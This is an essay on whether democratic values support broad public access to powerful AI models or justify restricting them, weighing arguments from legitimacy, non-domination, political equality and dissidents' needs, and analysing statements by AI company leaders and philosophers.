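# Democratic legitimacy and access to powerful technology: whether it should be open to many or held by a few

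## Democracy, legitimacy and access: what the question means

Democratic societies regularly have to decide who may use a powerful technology. They restrict certain medicines, sign treaties on nuclear weapons and regulate laboratories that handle hazardous material. In the 2020s the most disputed case has been artificial intelligence (AI), especially frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. People who want to limit access to these systems to a few mostly appeal to safety, while those who want to open it to many often appeal to democracy. The everyday form of the democratic argument is that power belongs to the people and AI is power, so everyone should have access to AI.

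Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made that argument at length on 10 August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He asks whether a few institutions or everyone will hold superintelligence, by which he means AI beyond human capacity. He argues that history has produced no one right answer about how to live, so each person should decide and have the means to act on the decision. He also argues that distributing superintelligence widely would set competing interests against each other, as democratic government does. In his example, someone with the only superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, even when wrong on the merits, but if everybody had such a lawyer, the courts would be fairer than they are today.

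Most of this argument is about results. On the separate question of who should choose between wide and narrow distribution, Zuckerberg grants that no one person, himself included, should decide alone. He offers a procedure within Meta, in which the board of directors approves the safety criteria for new models and reviews each release against them. He gives Meta's users no part in that procedure.

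Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had made a similar appeal in April. In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), he put "democratization" first among five principles, and included under it both giving everyone access to AI and making the key decisions about AI through democratic processes instead of leaving them to AI laboratories. A company can do the first without the second. As The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* pointed out, Altman's alternative to control by a few firms is a public equipped with AI, not many competing providers, so OpenAI can remain a central provider and still present itself as a force for decentralisation. Digital Trends' *Mark Zuckerberg wants AI superintelligence in everyone's hands* made a similar criticism of Meta, that access will not give users control over the infrastructure, the safeguards or the limits.

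The word "power" is also ambiguous. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar distinguishes "power to" from "power over". Power to is ability, a resource that some people have more of than others. Power over is a relation between people. Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do what he would not otherwise do, by harming or helping him, changing his options, or influencing his beliefs and desires. "Power belongs to the people" is a claim about power over, meaning that nobody may rule the rest without their consent. "AI is power" is most obviously true of power to, since AI lets people write software or get expert advice that they could not otherwise afford. An argument from these two premises is invalid if "power" changes meaning between them.

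A defender of the argument can repair it only by showing that AI is also a means of ruling people. Lazar has good evidence that it is. One of his examples is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and that informs decisions on pre-trial detention in the United States. In the past, no individual could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions except through legislatures and courts. The head of the company that makes COMPAS can now do so by telling the engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another. This power belongs to the people who design and own the system, so a member of the public who got a copy of COMPAS would not share in it. Lazar even counts chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude among the systems that exercise power over their own users.

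### Legitimacy, authority and good outcomes

Legitimacy is the moral right of a person or body to make and enforce a decision over others. Sociologists also use the word descriptively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes Max Weber's view that a regime is legitimate when the people who live under it have a certain faith in it. An AI company could easily be legitimate in the descriptive sense but not the moral one, since many users might trust it even though it has no right to decide a question for them.

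Authority, in the strict sense, is a right to be obeyed. When a body with authority gives a directive, the people under it have a duty to comply. On the philosopher Joseph Raz's account, the directive replaces some of their other reasons for acting, rather than just adding to them. Legitimacy and authority usually occur together, though philosophers such as Ronald Dworkin have held that a state may be permitted to issue commands that its citizens have no obligation to obey. For example, a government could have the right to ban the publication of a dangerous model and to enforce the ban, but it could still be an open question whether a researcher who thought the ban foolish had a moral duty to comply.

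Neither idea is the same as a good outcome. Philip Pettit, a leading theorist of the republican tradition, calls a state just if the social order it imposes promotes the freedom of all its citizens, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. He thinks a state can be either one without the other. John Rawls accepted that institutions can be legitimate but unjust, but denied that they can be just but illegitimate. Raz ties the right to rule much more closely to outcomes. He holds that an authority is normally justified when people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by following their own judgement. An unelected expert body could meet that condition, so a reader who accepts Raz's account will be more willing than Pettit to let specialists decide who gets a dangerous technology.

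Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, turns these distinctions into three questions about any exercise of power: what it is used for, how it is exercised, and who exercises it. Under the "how" question, power should reach no further than its purpose requires and should follow rules that people know in advance and that treat like cases alike. Those who live under it should be able to contest decisions and ultimately replace the decision-makers. The "who" question is whether these particular people have the right to wield the power at all, and Lazar thinks only democratic authorisation can give them the right to govern. His labels differ slightly from the definitions above. He uses "legitimacy" only for the "how" and "authority" for the "who", so legitimacy in the broad sense covers both.

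Lazar argues that a good purpose is not enough to justify power over others, because such power is open to objection whatever its purpose. If A has power over B, A might wrongfully interfere with B, and the two stand in a hierarchy. If A also has power over C and D, the four are not governing themselves together. A sufficiently good end may override these objections without answering them, whereas proper procedure and authorisation can answer them. Some philosophers, including Richard Arneson, hold that competence is enough and that nobody has a complaint if the powerful use their power wisely. Lazar rejects this, but his argument depends on treating equality and collective self-government as valuable in themselves, so someone who values them only for their effects has little reason to accept it.

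Lazar's best illustration is contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Smartphone apps could help to trace the contacts of infected people, but on most phones they worked well only through a Bluetooth protocol that Apple and Google had built. The two companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not feed into health authorities' manual tracing. Lazar leaves aside whether they weighed privacy against public health correctly. Even if they did, it is hard to believe that two companies, rather than the health authorities of democratic states, had the right to make that choice for everybody.

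For Lazar, to govern is to settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution runs. Private firms can do that too, and where the stakes are comparable to those of state power, the standards that apply to states have some force for them. A company that keeps an AI model to itself might object that it needs no right to rule because it is only declining to sell something, but Lazar would reply that the legal form does not matter. It is less certain how far this argument reaches. Deciding which requests a widely used chatbot will refuse looks a good deal like governing, while withholding a model that no outsider has ever used looks much less like it, unless the model gives its holder power over other people.

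### Degrees of access

Access is the ability to use a technology, and it comes in degrees. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes a range from models that may be known only to a select group of developers to systems that anyone can download in full. The four most important points on this range differ mainly in where the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are held. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without asking anyone's permission.

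| Degree of access | Who can use the model | Who can inspect it | Who can alter it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret model | Staff whom the developer selects | The same staff | The developer | The developer, without outsiders noticing |
| Vetted access | People or organisations that the developer or a government has approved | Approved users, as far as their terms allow | The developer, and approved users if they receive the weights | The developer or the government, as long as the weights stay in-house |
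| Hosted access | Any member of the public who accepts the terms and can pay any fee | Outsiders can test its answers but cannot read the weights | The developer; users only within the settings on offer | The developer |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone, though the developer may hold back the training data and code | Anyone | Nobody |

The secret model poses a further problem, because people cannot authorise or contest a power they do not know about. Lazar gives the example of a town that appoints 100 litter constables at random, tells only the constables, and keeps no record. None of them can show that they have any right to issue a penalty, so he concludes that the town has failed to give them authority. By the same reasoning, a developer could not legitimately use a secret model to govern people. Lazar's remedy, however, is a duty to explain. The public needs to know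 what the powerful are doing and by what right, and it could know both without operating the model.

The limits a developer announces on access to a technology may no longer hold two weeks later. How well vetting controls access to a model depends largely on whether approved users reach it through a service or receive its weights. In February 2023 Meta released its language model LLaMA case by case to academic researchers and others, to prevent misuse. Seger and colleagues report that a week later the weights had leaked and anyone could download them. Withholding code does not guarantee control either. Google researchers who had found a way to clone styles in generated images published their method but withheld the code, citing the risk that malicious parties would mislead viewers. Within 11 days one person had reproduced the technique on a freely available image model and published the result.

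By "having" AI, most people mean hosted access. The developer can monitor use, refuse requests, change the model overnight or close the service, and users who have built their work around it must accept whatever the developer decides. Political theorists call it domination when someone is subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if the other never interferes. Open weights remove that dependence for anyone who has a copy and the machines to run it, but they also prevent an elected government from recalling the copy later, even if it has good reason to.

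Unless the law intervenes, the developer chooses among these degrees of access. The developer also chooses the training data and decides what the model will refuse. Someone who downloads open weights can undo some of those choices in a private copy, but had no say in whether the weights were published.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Companies use "democratising AI" to mean different things, and Seger and colleagues found four meanings. The first is the democratisation of use, which means making AI easier for a wide range of people to use. Stability AI promised that its image generator, Stable Diffusion, would let billions of people make art within seconds, and Microsoft spoke of taking AI out of the ivory tower and building it into every application. The second is the democratisation of development, which means bringing more people into designing and building AI. In the BigScience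 project, which the AI company Hugging Face coordinated and the French government funded, more than 1,000 volunteers spent a year building BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages.

The third meaning concerns profits. The aim is to spread the wealth that AI brings to those who build and control it, through taxes, philanthropy or a contract. The proposed Windfall Clause is one such contract. A firm that adopts it binds itself to donate a meaningful part of its profits once they pass a substantial fraction of the world's annual economic output, say 1 per cent. Seger's later post, *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratization"?*, widened this category from profits to benefits.

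The fourth is the democratisation of governance, which spreads influence over decisions about whether, how and by whom AI is used, developed and shared. Legislatures and regulators can do this, and so can citizens' assemblies. Their members are chosen by lot to mirror the population, and they deliberate after hearing from experts. Meta has run national and transnational pilots of such deliberation to help with contested questions of value, and has since expanded them into a near-global process. A company that delegates decisions this way can also stop delegating them. Seger and colleagues describe the goal of democratic governance as legitimacy, by which they mean acceptance that the process was fair and well considered. That is closer to Weber's sense of the word than to a right to decide.

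Democratizing governance can conflict with democratizing use, development and profits, because only the other three are about getting something into more hands. The clearest case is Stability AI, which made Stable Diffusion free for anyone to download and modify. Its chief executive at the time, Emad Mostaque, explained that he trusted the community more than "a centralized, unelected entity" in control of the most powerful technology in the world. Seger notes the irony that one unelected company had decided, for everyone, to make freely available a system that people could easily use to make fake and damaging images of real persons. The decision made use and development more democratic, but it was not made democratically. If the people affected would have preferred some restriction, the company overrode them, and if they would have preferred none, it matched their wishes only by luck. The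 contact-tracing case raised the same problem, with a design choice rather than a release.

People can benefit from a tool without having access to it. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI for drug discovery. Relatively few people, mostly pharmaceutical researchers, would gain much from using it, and others could easily repurpose it to find toxins for chemical weapons. A designated group could run the tool under controls, and everyone in need could receive the resulting medicines.

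Seger and colleagues conclude from cases like these that governance comes first. They hold that wider use, development and profit-sharing are good when they fit the interests and values of the people they affect, and that if a democratic process would choose to limit access, limiting it is the democratic option. They suggest that speakers who only mean wide availability should say "broad accessibility" and not mention democracy. Their point about wording is persuasive, but their political argument assumes that a majority may grant or refuse access. A defender of open AI can dispute that, just as a defender of free speech denies that a vote could settle who may publish a newspaper. The defender of open AI has to show that access to AI resembles free speech in the relevant respect, and using the word "democratise" does not show this.

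In *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, the philosopher Ting-an Lin uses a harsher term for the loose usage, "democracy washing", which means applying the label so generally that a practice escapes scrutiny it ought to get. Lin considers three of the four meanings (use, development and governance) and finds that each has versions that could reduce unjust hierarchies of power and others that could entrench them. She also distinguishes democratizing AI from "AI for democracy", which means using AI to strengthen democratic government. If a parliament consulted its citizens with the help of a model that a single company owns and nobody else may inspect, that would be AI for democracy, but the AI would not be democratic in any of Seger's senses except perhaps the first.

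### How AI researchers use the word

The slide from democracy to access is common in technical research as well as in corporate publicity. In *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2024) examined how the word and its relatives are used in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, and machine learning (ML), in which systems learn from data. They took papers published before 24 November 2023 in the main archive of NLP research and at three leading ML conferences, and extracted every sentence containing the letters "democra", except in "democrats". This produced 4,203 excerpts from more than 1,500 papers (the paper gives both 1,537 and 1,709). They used an automatic filter to remove names of organisations, sample data and the like, then read the remaining 2,273 excerpts and kept 916, from 506 papers,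 that used the word as part of the paper's own argument or evidence.

Two members of the team sorted these excerpts by theme and labelled the values that each associated with democracy. The largest theme was democratisation, with 213 papers. Another 67 discussed things that democracy needs or benefits from, 58 discussed dangers to it, and 35 used it as a mathematical idea, for instance by giving each of several programs one vote. Researchers who wrote about democratising something tied it overwhelmingly to access, ease of use and lower cost, while those who wrote about democracy in other contexts tied it to deliberation, debate, diversity and collective decisions.

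Subramonian and colleagues report that the papers most often used "democratization" to mean only ease of access, though they give no single percentage for this use. They call the word a misnomer for "access". Of the 213 papers, 59 per cent did not state what would bring the democratisation about, and 75 per cent did not state what it was for. Among those that did, the usual causes were savings in computing power, time and money, and the usual goals were more access and use without expertise. The team also read 30 of the papers in full, in case the excerpts had missed a relevant discussion, and found that none discussed what was being democratised or set out a plan for doing it.

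The numbers are somewhat uncertain. The two annotators agreed almost perfectly on themes but much less on values and other concepts, where they scored 0.349 on Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Subramonian and colleagues argue that chance agreement is unlikely with 110 possible labels, but this is not a strong defence of the score because kappa already discounts chance agreement. A single author coded the causes and goals. Still, the contrast between the two vocabularies is large, and the close reading supports it.

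Their most useful observation is that "access" has a respectable meaning in democratic theory. Radical egalitarians hold that all people must have equal access to the processes by which a society makes its decisions. The papers on democratisation use similar language, but they describe access to a product and do not explain how the two are related.

### The everyday argument in numbered form

Written out with its missing steps, and with "power" in one sense throughout, the everyday argument runs as follows.

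1. In a democracy political power belongs to the people, so each person has a claim to an equal say in how anyone exercises governing power over them.
2. Powerful AI gives its holders governing power over other people.
3. Each person therefore has a claim to an equal say over powerful AI (from 1 and 2).
4. A person has a say over powerful AI only if that person has access to it. **This is the step from "a say" to "access", and it is the one that needs defence.**
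5. Each person therefore has a claim to access to powerful AI (from 3 and 4, given that a claim to something carries a claim to whatever it requires).
6. Whoever restricts access to powerful AI therefore withholds something to which people have a democratic claim (from 5).

Premise 1 is close to a definition of democracy, although those who think competence gives a right to rule will resist it. Premise 2 is already true of some systems and may become true of more. Premise 4 is false as stated. Voters in a democracy have a say over nuclear weapons, prescription drugs and speed limits through elections and legislation, without having to own the weapons or sell the drugs. A subscriber to a hosted model, meanwhile, has access but no say. A defender of broad access therefore needs a better premise. One option is to argue that a formal say is worth little if a few holders of AI are strong enough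 to ignore it, so people need access to make their votes count. Another is to drop the appeal to a say and treat access as a freedom that even a majority would need strong reasons to limit.

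## Arguments from democratic values to broad access

At least four arguments for broad access start from equal respect, freedom from domination, political equality and the problem-solving ability of large groups. None of them equates using a technology with having a say over it. Most democrats accept these values, so the disputes are about whether they justify access and, if so, how much.

### Equal respect

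One argument for broad access starts from the right to vote. Adult citizens vote on matters as grave as war and criminal punishment without having to pass an examination, so it may seem odd for the same society to decide that it cannot trust most of them with powerful software.

1. A democracy gives every adult citizen a share in its gravest decisions without first testing their judgement or motives.
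2. It does this because it owes each citizen equal respect, as someone able to judge both common affairs and their own.
3. Refusing someone a tool because they might misuse it, without evidence about them in particular, denies them that respect.
4. Restricting powerful AI to approved users refuses it to everybody else on that ground.
5. Restricting powerful AI to approved users therefore denies most citizens equal respect.

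Premise 3 has some support in the philosophy of paternalism. Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that paternalism wrongs people by putting someone else's judgement in place of their own on matters that are properly theirs to control. The argument applies to a company that withholds medical information from an adult because it might frighten her, but not to one that refuses to help her break into a hospital's computers, since those are not hers to control.

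The main problem with arguing from votes to tools is that a vote is pooled with millions of others, whereas one person can use a tool alone. Suppose a country has ten million voters, and one in a million of them wants to kill as many people as possible. Their ten votes will almost never change an election. Even if they did, they could only help elect a candidate on the ballot, whom courts and a legislature would still constrain. But if each of the ten has a tool capable of mass killing, the other 9,999,990 voters cannot stop them by outvoting them. People can support universal suffrage because they trust the electorate as a whole, while deeply distrusting some of its members.

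A defender of broad access can reply that democracies already trust individuals with things they could misuse alone, such as cars, kitchen knives and chemistry textbooks. Democracies accept that some people will misuse them, and punish those who do. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), the opening post of a blog by OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, states the principle that individual autonomy depends on individual responsibility for misuse. This reply holds when one person can do only limited damage and the police can find the culprit. It fails for a capability that lets one person kill thousands, because no punishment afterwards would be adequate and some attackers do not expect to survive.

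Cars also show that requiring people to pass a test need not be disrespectful. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's plan of June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compare AI to the automobile, which they think became broadly beneficial only because societies built seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests around it. A driving licence is a kind of vetted access, but any adult can get one by passing the same test as everyone else. A company's list of approved users, drawn from its largest customers, is much harder to reconcile with equal respect, because an ordinary person has no way to qualify.

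So the argument supports hosted access to most capabilities, and vetted access to those that one person could use to do grave harm, under public criteria that anyone may try to meet. It gives less support to open weights, because a hosted service that refuses the same dangerous request from everyone does not rank any citizen below another. Such a service may still show too little respect for all citizens by refusing harmless requests.

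### Non-domination

The republican argument concerns who can take a tool away. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, and the standard example of domination is the slave of a kind master. Even if the master never gives an unwelcome order, the slave does as he pleases only because the master lets him.

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit proposes an "eyeball test" for how much protection a free person needs. People have enough when they can look one another in the eye without reason for the fear or deference that a power of interference might inspire. The fear has to be reasonable by the standards of their society, so mere timidity does not count. The test applies easily to anyone who depends on a service that someone else controls, though Pettit did not write it for software.

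1. One party dominates another if it can interfere at will in choices that matter to the other, even if it never does.
2. People who have built their work or studies around a hosted model depend on it for choices that matter to them.
3. The developer can withdraw, alter or degrade the model at will.
4. The developer therefore dominates those people (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. A democracy should protect its citizens from domination.
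6. The way to protect them is to secure access that no developer can take back.
7. A democracy should therefore secure such access (from 4, 5 and 6).

Premise 3 is true of hosted access in general, and Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* notes that operators can also raise prices. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski writes that Anthropic adopted a policy under which it could silently degrade some of its model's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing system. Pettit counts misleading people about their options as interference, along with removing or replacing those options, and a researcher who unknowingly receives degraded answers is misled in this way.

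Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested, but Konwinski complains that the company assumed the decision was its to make. A republican would agree that users who rely on a company's dislike of bad publicity still depend on its will. A republican would therefore reject the argument that the reversal proves users are safe enough because a company that needs customers has to listen to them.

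Competition is a more serious difficulty for the argument. A programmer who can move to a rival model in an afternoon has little to fear from any one developer. How much a developer dominates its users therefore depends on how many adequate providers there are and how easily users can switch. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that precautionary rules will leave users and businesses reliant on a handful of firms. If so, restrictions that a government adopts for safety also strengthen the republican case against them, because they leave users with fewer alternatives.

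The argument is also stronger for existing users, who lose an option when a service closes, than for members of the public who want a model they have never had.

Open access may also replace one kind of domination with another. Pettit worries about private power as well as state power, and wants a state strong enough to protect people from each other. If anyone can download a model that is good at breaking into computers, a small business is exposed to the will of anyone who wants to extort money from it. Ball thinks the balance of power is wrong if any malicious individual can trivially harm thousands or millions of people, but also if individuals lack broad access to, and control over, the tools through which they express their freedom.

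The usual reply is that the law already restrains private users. Extortion is a crime, but closing a customer's account normally is not, so only the developer can act with impunity. The business can also use the same model to find and fix its own weaknesses. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. Even if that is true in general, the law does little against an anonymous attacker abroad, and a developer cannot recall weights the attacker has downloaded.

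Premise 6 is the weakest, because handing out copies of the technology is only one way to end domination. Republicans usually want private power brought under control, which the law can also do. An electricity company could ruin a household by cutting off its supply, so many countries require the company to give notice and reasons and allow the household to appeal. Parliament could similarly require AI developers to announce changes, justify closing an account before an independent body, and let users take their data elsewhere. A user with those rights could criticise her provider without fear. Non-domination therefore supports hosted access with legal guarantees in a state with independent courts, but it supports open weights where the courts cannot restrain the provider or where people have reason to fear the government itself.

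Open weights do not entirely end dependence on the developer. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares Chinese developers, which give away model weights and sell the products around them, to Huawei, which sold telecommunications equipment. In both cases, the paper argues, customers come to depend on the supplier. A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer turns hostile, but its user may still need that developer for the next version.

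### Activists under authoritarian rule

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, argues that people threatened by their own government need open-weight models (*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, *Journal of Democracy*, 2026). Gladstein imagines a dissident planning a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company's servers. Governments can ask the company for information on its users, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal it. With open weights, she can run a model on her own machine, and nobody else sees what she asks.

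He adds that closed models generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people. He also reports that he has spent two years helping activists, including the Serbian organiser Srdja Popovic and the Venezuelan opposition politician Leopoldo López, to use AI. By describing what they wanted to an AI agent, activists have made online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. Human rights groups have plenty of ideas but few staff, so an assistant that can write software is very useful to them.

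The privacy concern is valid even in countries with independent courts. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports that in January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to news organisations suing it for copyright infringement. Identifying details were removed from the conversations, and OpenAI could contest the order in court, but a dissident could not expect a secret police force to allow either safeguard.

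It is less clear that she can run a model good enough for her purposes. Gladstein concedes that local AI is at an early stage and that models small enough for a phone cannot run the agents activists need. According to the Atlantic Council, more than thirty laptops were due to go on sale in autumn 2026 with up to 128 gigabytes of memory, enough to run models of about 120 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1,400 gigabytes, about eleven times the laptops' maximum memory. An organisation abroad could run the large model for activists on its own servers, but the activists would then have to trust that organisation.

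A government can download the same open weights as its dissidents. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) describes Yuri, a pensioner in Astrakhan who received three years of restricted freedom for writing "No to War" on buildings. The authorities identified him from surveillance footage, and a private chatbot would not have hidden him from the cameras. Much of the state's advantage comes from its cameras, biometric databases and police, which open weights do not give to its opponents.

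That does not refute Gladstein's case, because the state would still have the cameras if weights stayed closed. The fair comparison is between a dissident with a private model and the same dissident without one, facing a state that has its own AI either way. He is probably right that she is better off with the model, unless the state gains more from open weights than she does. His evidence does not show which of them gains more, because it comes from his own experience with the activists he has trained and does not measure what governments have done with the same models.

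Another problem is that, according to Global Voices, Chinese developers build party censorship into their models, so users cannot get an answer about the Tiananmen Square protests. Because the weights are open, someone with the skill can modify the models, as the article acknowledges, but most activists would have to rely on somebody else to do it.

Of the arguments considered here, Gladstein's is the most direct case for open weights, and neither hosted nor vetted access would meet the dissidents' need. The argument does not extend to every model, because a dissident needs help with planning, writing and coding but has no use for a model that can design a pathogen. If developers can remove the dangerous abilities and leave the useful ones, she loses little from restrictions. Separating them is difficult for hacking, because a model that is good at writing secure communication tools is likely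 to be good at finding weaknesses in other people's tools.

### Altman on liberty and concentration

In 2026 Altman voiced the republican fear of concentrated power and added a comparison of risks. In a speech in Delhi on 19 February, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he called democratisation "the only fair and safe path forward" and said that centralising AI in one company or country could lead to ruin. He argued that sharing control means accepting that some things will go wrong in order to avoid one enormous failure, a totalitarian control that nobody could undo. He rejected the idea of accepting "effective totalitarianism in exchange for a cure for cancer".

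Altman has repeated the theme since. In June, he and Pachocki wrote that concentrated power creates fragility, and made it a goal of OpenAI to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can do). *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that in September he named too much concentration of power as one of two dangers that could derail AI. The other was failing to keep it under human control. In October he told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits. Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* quotes the remark along with furious responses from his critics.

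The comparison works only if the failures that come with sharing are smaller, or easier to recover from, than the failure that comes with concentration. Altman's example in Delhi casts doubt on this. He expects openly available biological models that could help people create new pathogens, and an engineered pandemic could also be an enormous failure. His answer is that society should become resilient by building defences against such threats. That may be right in the long run, but it is no reason to release a dangerous capability before those defences exist.

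Altman allows for this. In April, he wrote that he could imagine periods in which OpenAI would have to trade some empowerment for more resilience, and the June plan calls for an international organisation that could help to slow frontier development when necessary. He was less careful on the *Relentless* podcast, where, according to News Anyway, he said that every time humanity has traded liberty for safety "it's been a long-term net loss". Driving licences, which his June plan cites with approval, also trade liberty for safety, and few people regret having them.

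His proposals also leave OpenAI with much of the power he warns about, since OpenAI would host the personal AGI it provides. In Delhi he said that a democratic future must give people "agency and power" as well as tools and wealth. If the danger is that one company might control technology everyone depends on, giving everyone an account with that company widens that dependence, and only outside control over the company would reduce the danger.

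### Political equality and fair opportunity

Another argument concerns equality among citizens, regardless of who provides the technology. Rawls held that equal political rights are not enough if the rich can make much better use of them. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he required society to secure the "fair value" of the political liberties, which means that citizens with similar ability and motivation should have roughly equal chances of influencing policy and holding office, whatever their social class. He made a similar demand for jobs and careers, which he called fair equality of opportunity. The argument applies both principles to AI.

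1. Citizens with similar ability and motivation should have roughly equal chances of influencing politics and of getting desirable positions.
2. Powerful AI greatly improves a person's ability to research, argue, organise and compete for work.
3. If wealth or connections decide who has powerful AI, citizens with similar ability and motivation will have unequal chances (from 2).
4. A democracy therefore has reason to give everyone access to powerful AI (from 1 and 3).

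Suppose a construction company and local residents disagree over a new road. The company has a frontier model that reads every planning document overnight and drafts a detailed answer to each objection, while the residents have no such model and only a few evenings to prepare. Both sides have the same legal right to be heard, but the company is much more likely to win.

Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, thinks AI threatens the basis of equal voting. He claims that "one person, one vote" assumes citizens bring roughly uniform cognitive capacity to a collective decision. Once that capacity depends on which model a person can run, he argues, people need access to frontier models to participate effectively. The premise about voting is doubtful, because citizens have always differed greatly in education, free time and the advice they can afford, and most supporters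 of democracy defend equal votes by appeal to equal status. His conclusion about access does not depend on this premise, however, since AI can widen existing differences in influence.

Relational egalitarians reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. In "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argued that equality is about how people relate to one another, and that a society should guarantee everyone the capabilities they need to avoid oppression and take part as an equal citizen. Niko Kolodny defends democracy by arguing that equal opportunity to influence political decisions keeps some people from being subordinate to others. Neither view requires everyone to have the same goods. Applied to AI, Anderson's view implies that people need enough access to deal with an employer, an official or a political opponent without being at their mercy. Someone who has that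 much has no complaint merely because a physicist has a better model.

One objection is that a society can secure fair chances without giving everyone the technology. A defendant with a competent lawyer can get a fair trial without having a law degree. Similarly, the residents could take their planning documents to a public advice service that uses AI on their behalf. Rawls himself wanted to protect political equality partly by keeping money out of politics, through public funding of elections and limits on contributions. A legislature could likewise restrict how companies use AI in lobbying.

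Equal access may not produce equal influence. Zuckerberg's example of a courtroom where everybody has a superintelligent lawyer depends on the lawyers being equally good. But one litigant may be able to pay for one copy of the model for an hour, and the other for a thousand copies for a month. Open weights have the same problem because, as Truthout observes, they serve organisations with the computing power and expertise to run them.

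How much this matters depends on how influence grows with computing power. Suppose the company has a thousand times the residents' computing power. If influence is proportional to computing power, the company has a thousand times their influence, and giving both sides the same model does nothing to close the gap. If influence instead grows as the logarithm of one plus computing power, measured in units of the residents' computing power, the company has only about ten times their influence. Reading the planning documents is probably closer to the logarithmic case, since once a model has found the relevant clause there is little more to find. A campaign that sends a different message to every voter is closer to the proportional case, because each extra message can reach another person.

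The defender can therefore reply that basic access helps most where returns diminish quickly, as they do in many of the dealings that matter to Anderson, such as understanding a contract or appealing against a benefits decision. A public advice service would help with these too, but people also need to argue against the government, and they may not want to prepare their case on a service it runs.

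Lovén argues that outsiders need published weights to audit models, but that without public computing, only those who own the hardware can do so. If there is public computing but the weights are closed, he argues, whoever runs the public facility decides who may use the model. He therefore wants governments to link the two, for example by requiring publicly funded computing cooperatives to give access to open models. He names the European Union's AI Factories and the United States National AI Research Resource as existing examples of public computing.

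Political equality thus supports a guaranteed minimum of hosted access that anyone can afford, with public computing for those who need more, and it supports open weights only as part of such a scheme. But no amount of access to ordinary AI tools may be enough to remedy one form of inequality. Ball points out that rulers have always needed large numbers of people to serve as soldiers, staff the bureaucracy and pay taxes, which gave the people bargaining power. If machines can do the fighting and administration, and data centres supply the revenue, a government might keep holding elections without needing anyone's cooperation, and citizens would have lost that bargaining power even if they had excellent personal AI assistants.

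### The Right to AI

In *Position: The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) propose that everyone affected by AI systems has a right to shape, critique and govern them. The idea comes from the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who claimed in 1968 that residents have a "right to the city", a collective right to shape it instead of leaving it to planners and markets. Mushkani and colleagues regard AI as infrastructure, like the city, because it affects nearly everyone, has an essential role in daily life and needs collective management.

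Advocates of broad access offer four justifications. People should have input into decisions that affect them, and AI now influences decisions on loans and university admissions. Systems built without the involvement of minorities tend to misrepresent their values. If a few companies control AI, they could narrow what people think and say. And the public produced the data the models learned from, so it should share in governing them.

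Despite its name, the proposal gives only modest support to broad access. Mushkani and colleagues want to move from "mere access" to a "power right", meaning a right to influence how AI develops. They adapt Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, which runs from manipulation up to citizen control. Their lowest tier consists of consumers who use AI services but have no substantive input. To move people up, they propose local AI councils, public audits and data infrastructure that communities manage cooperatively.

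The argument from data is the most likely to support access, because it resembles a claim by contributors to use what they helped make. But contributors can get a fair return in other ways, including money or free public services. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Mushkani and colleagues cite as a precedent, can also be read as not requiring access. It covers sharing in scientific advancement and its benefits, and people can benefit from a tool without using it, as patients do when AI helps discover a drug.

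The proposal's main difficulty is that a frontier model affects people in almost every country. If everyone affected has a right to govern it, thousands of local councils may want incompatible things from one system, and someone has to decide between them. Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that participation can become tokenistic when organisers invite people but give them no real power to decide. Open weights would ease the conflict because each community could alter its own copy, but no council could then prevent another from making a dangerous version.

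### Many minds

The last argument is that broad access makes AI itself better. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argued that large and inclusive groups often make better decisions than small groups of experts. She drew on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which each person searches for better solutions with a few habitual methods and stops when those methods find no improvement. People with the same training tend to get stuck on the same solution, but in a diverse group someone else can often improve on it, so the group stops only where every member is stuck. The model assumes that every member has some competence, and the mathematician Abigail Thompson has argued that Hong and Page's theorem is too trivial to support conclusions about society. The more modest claim that people with different experience notice different things is hard to deny.

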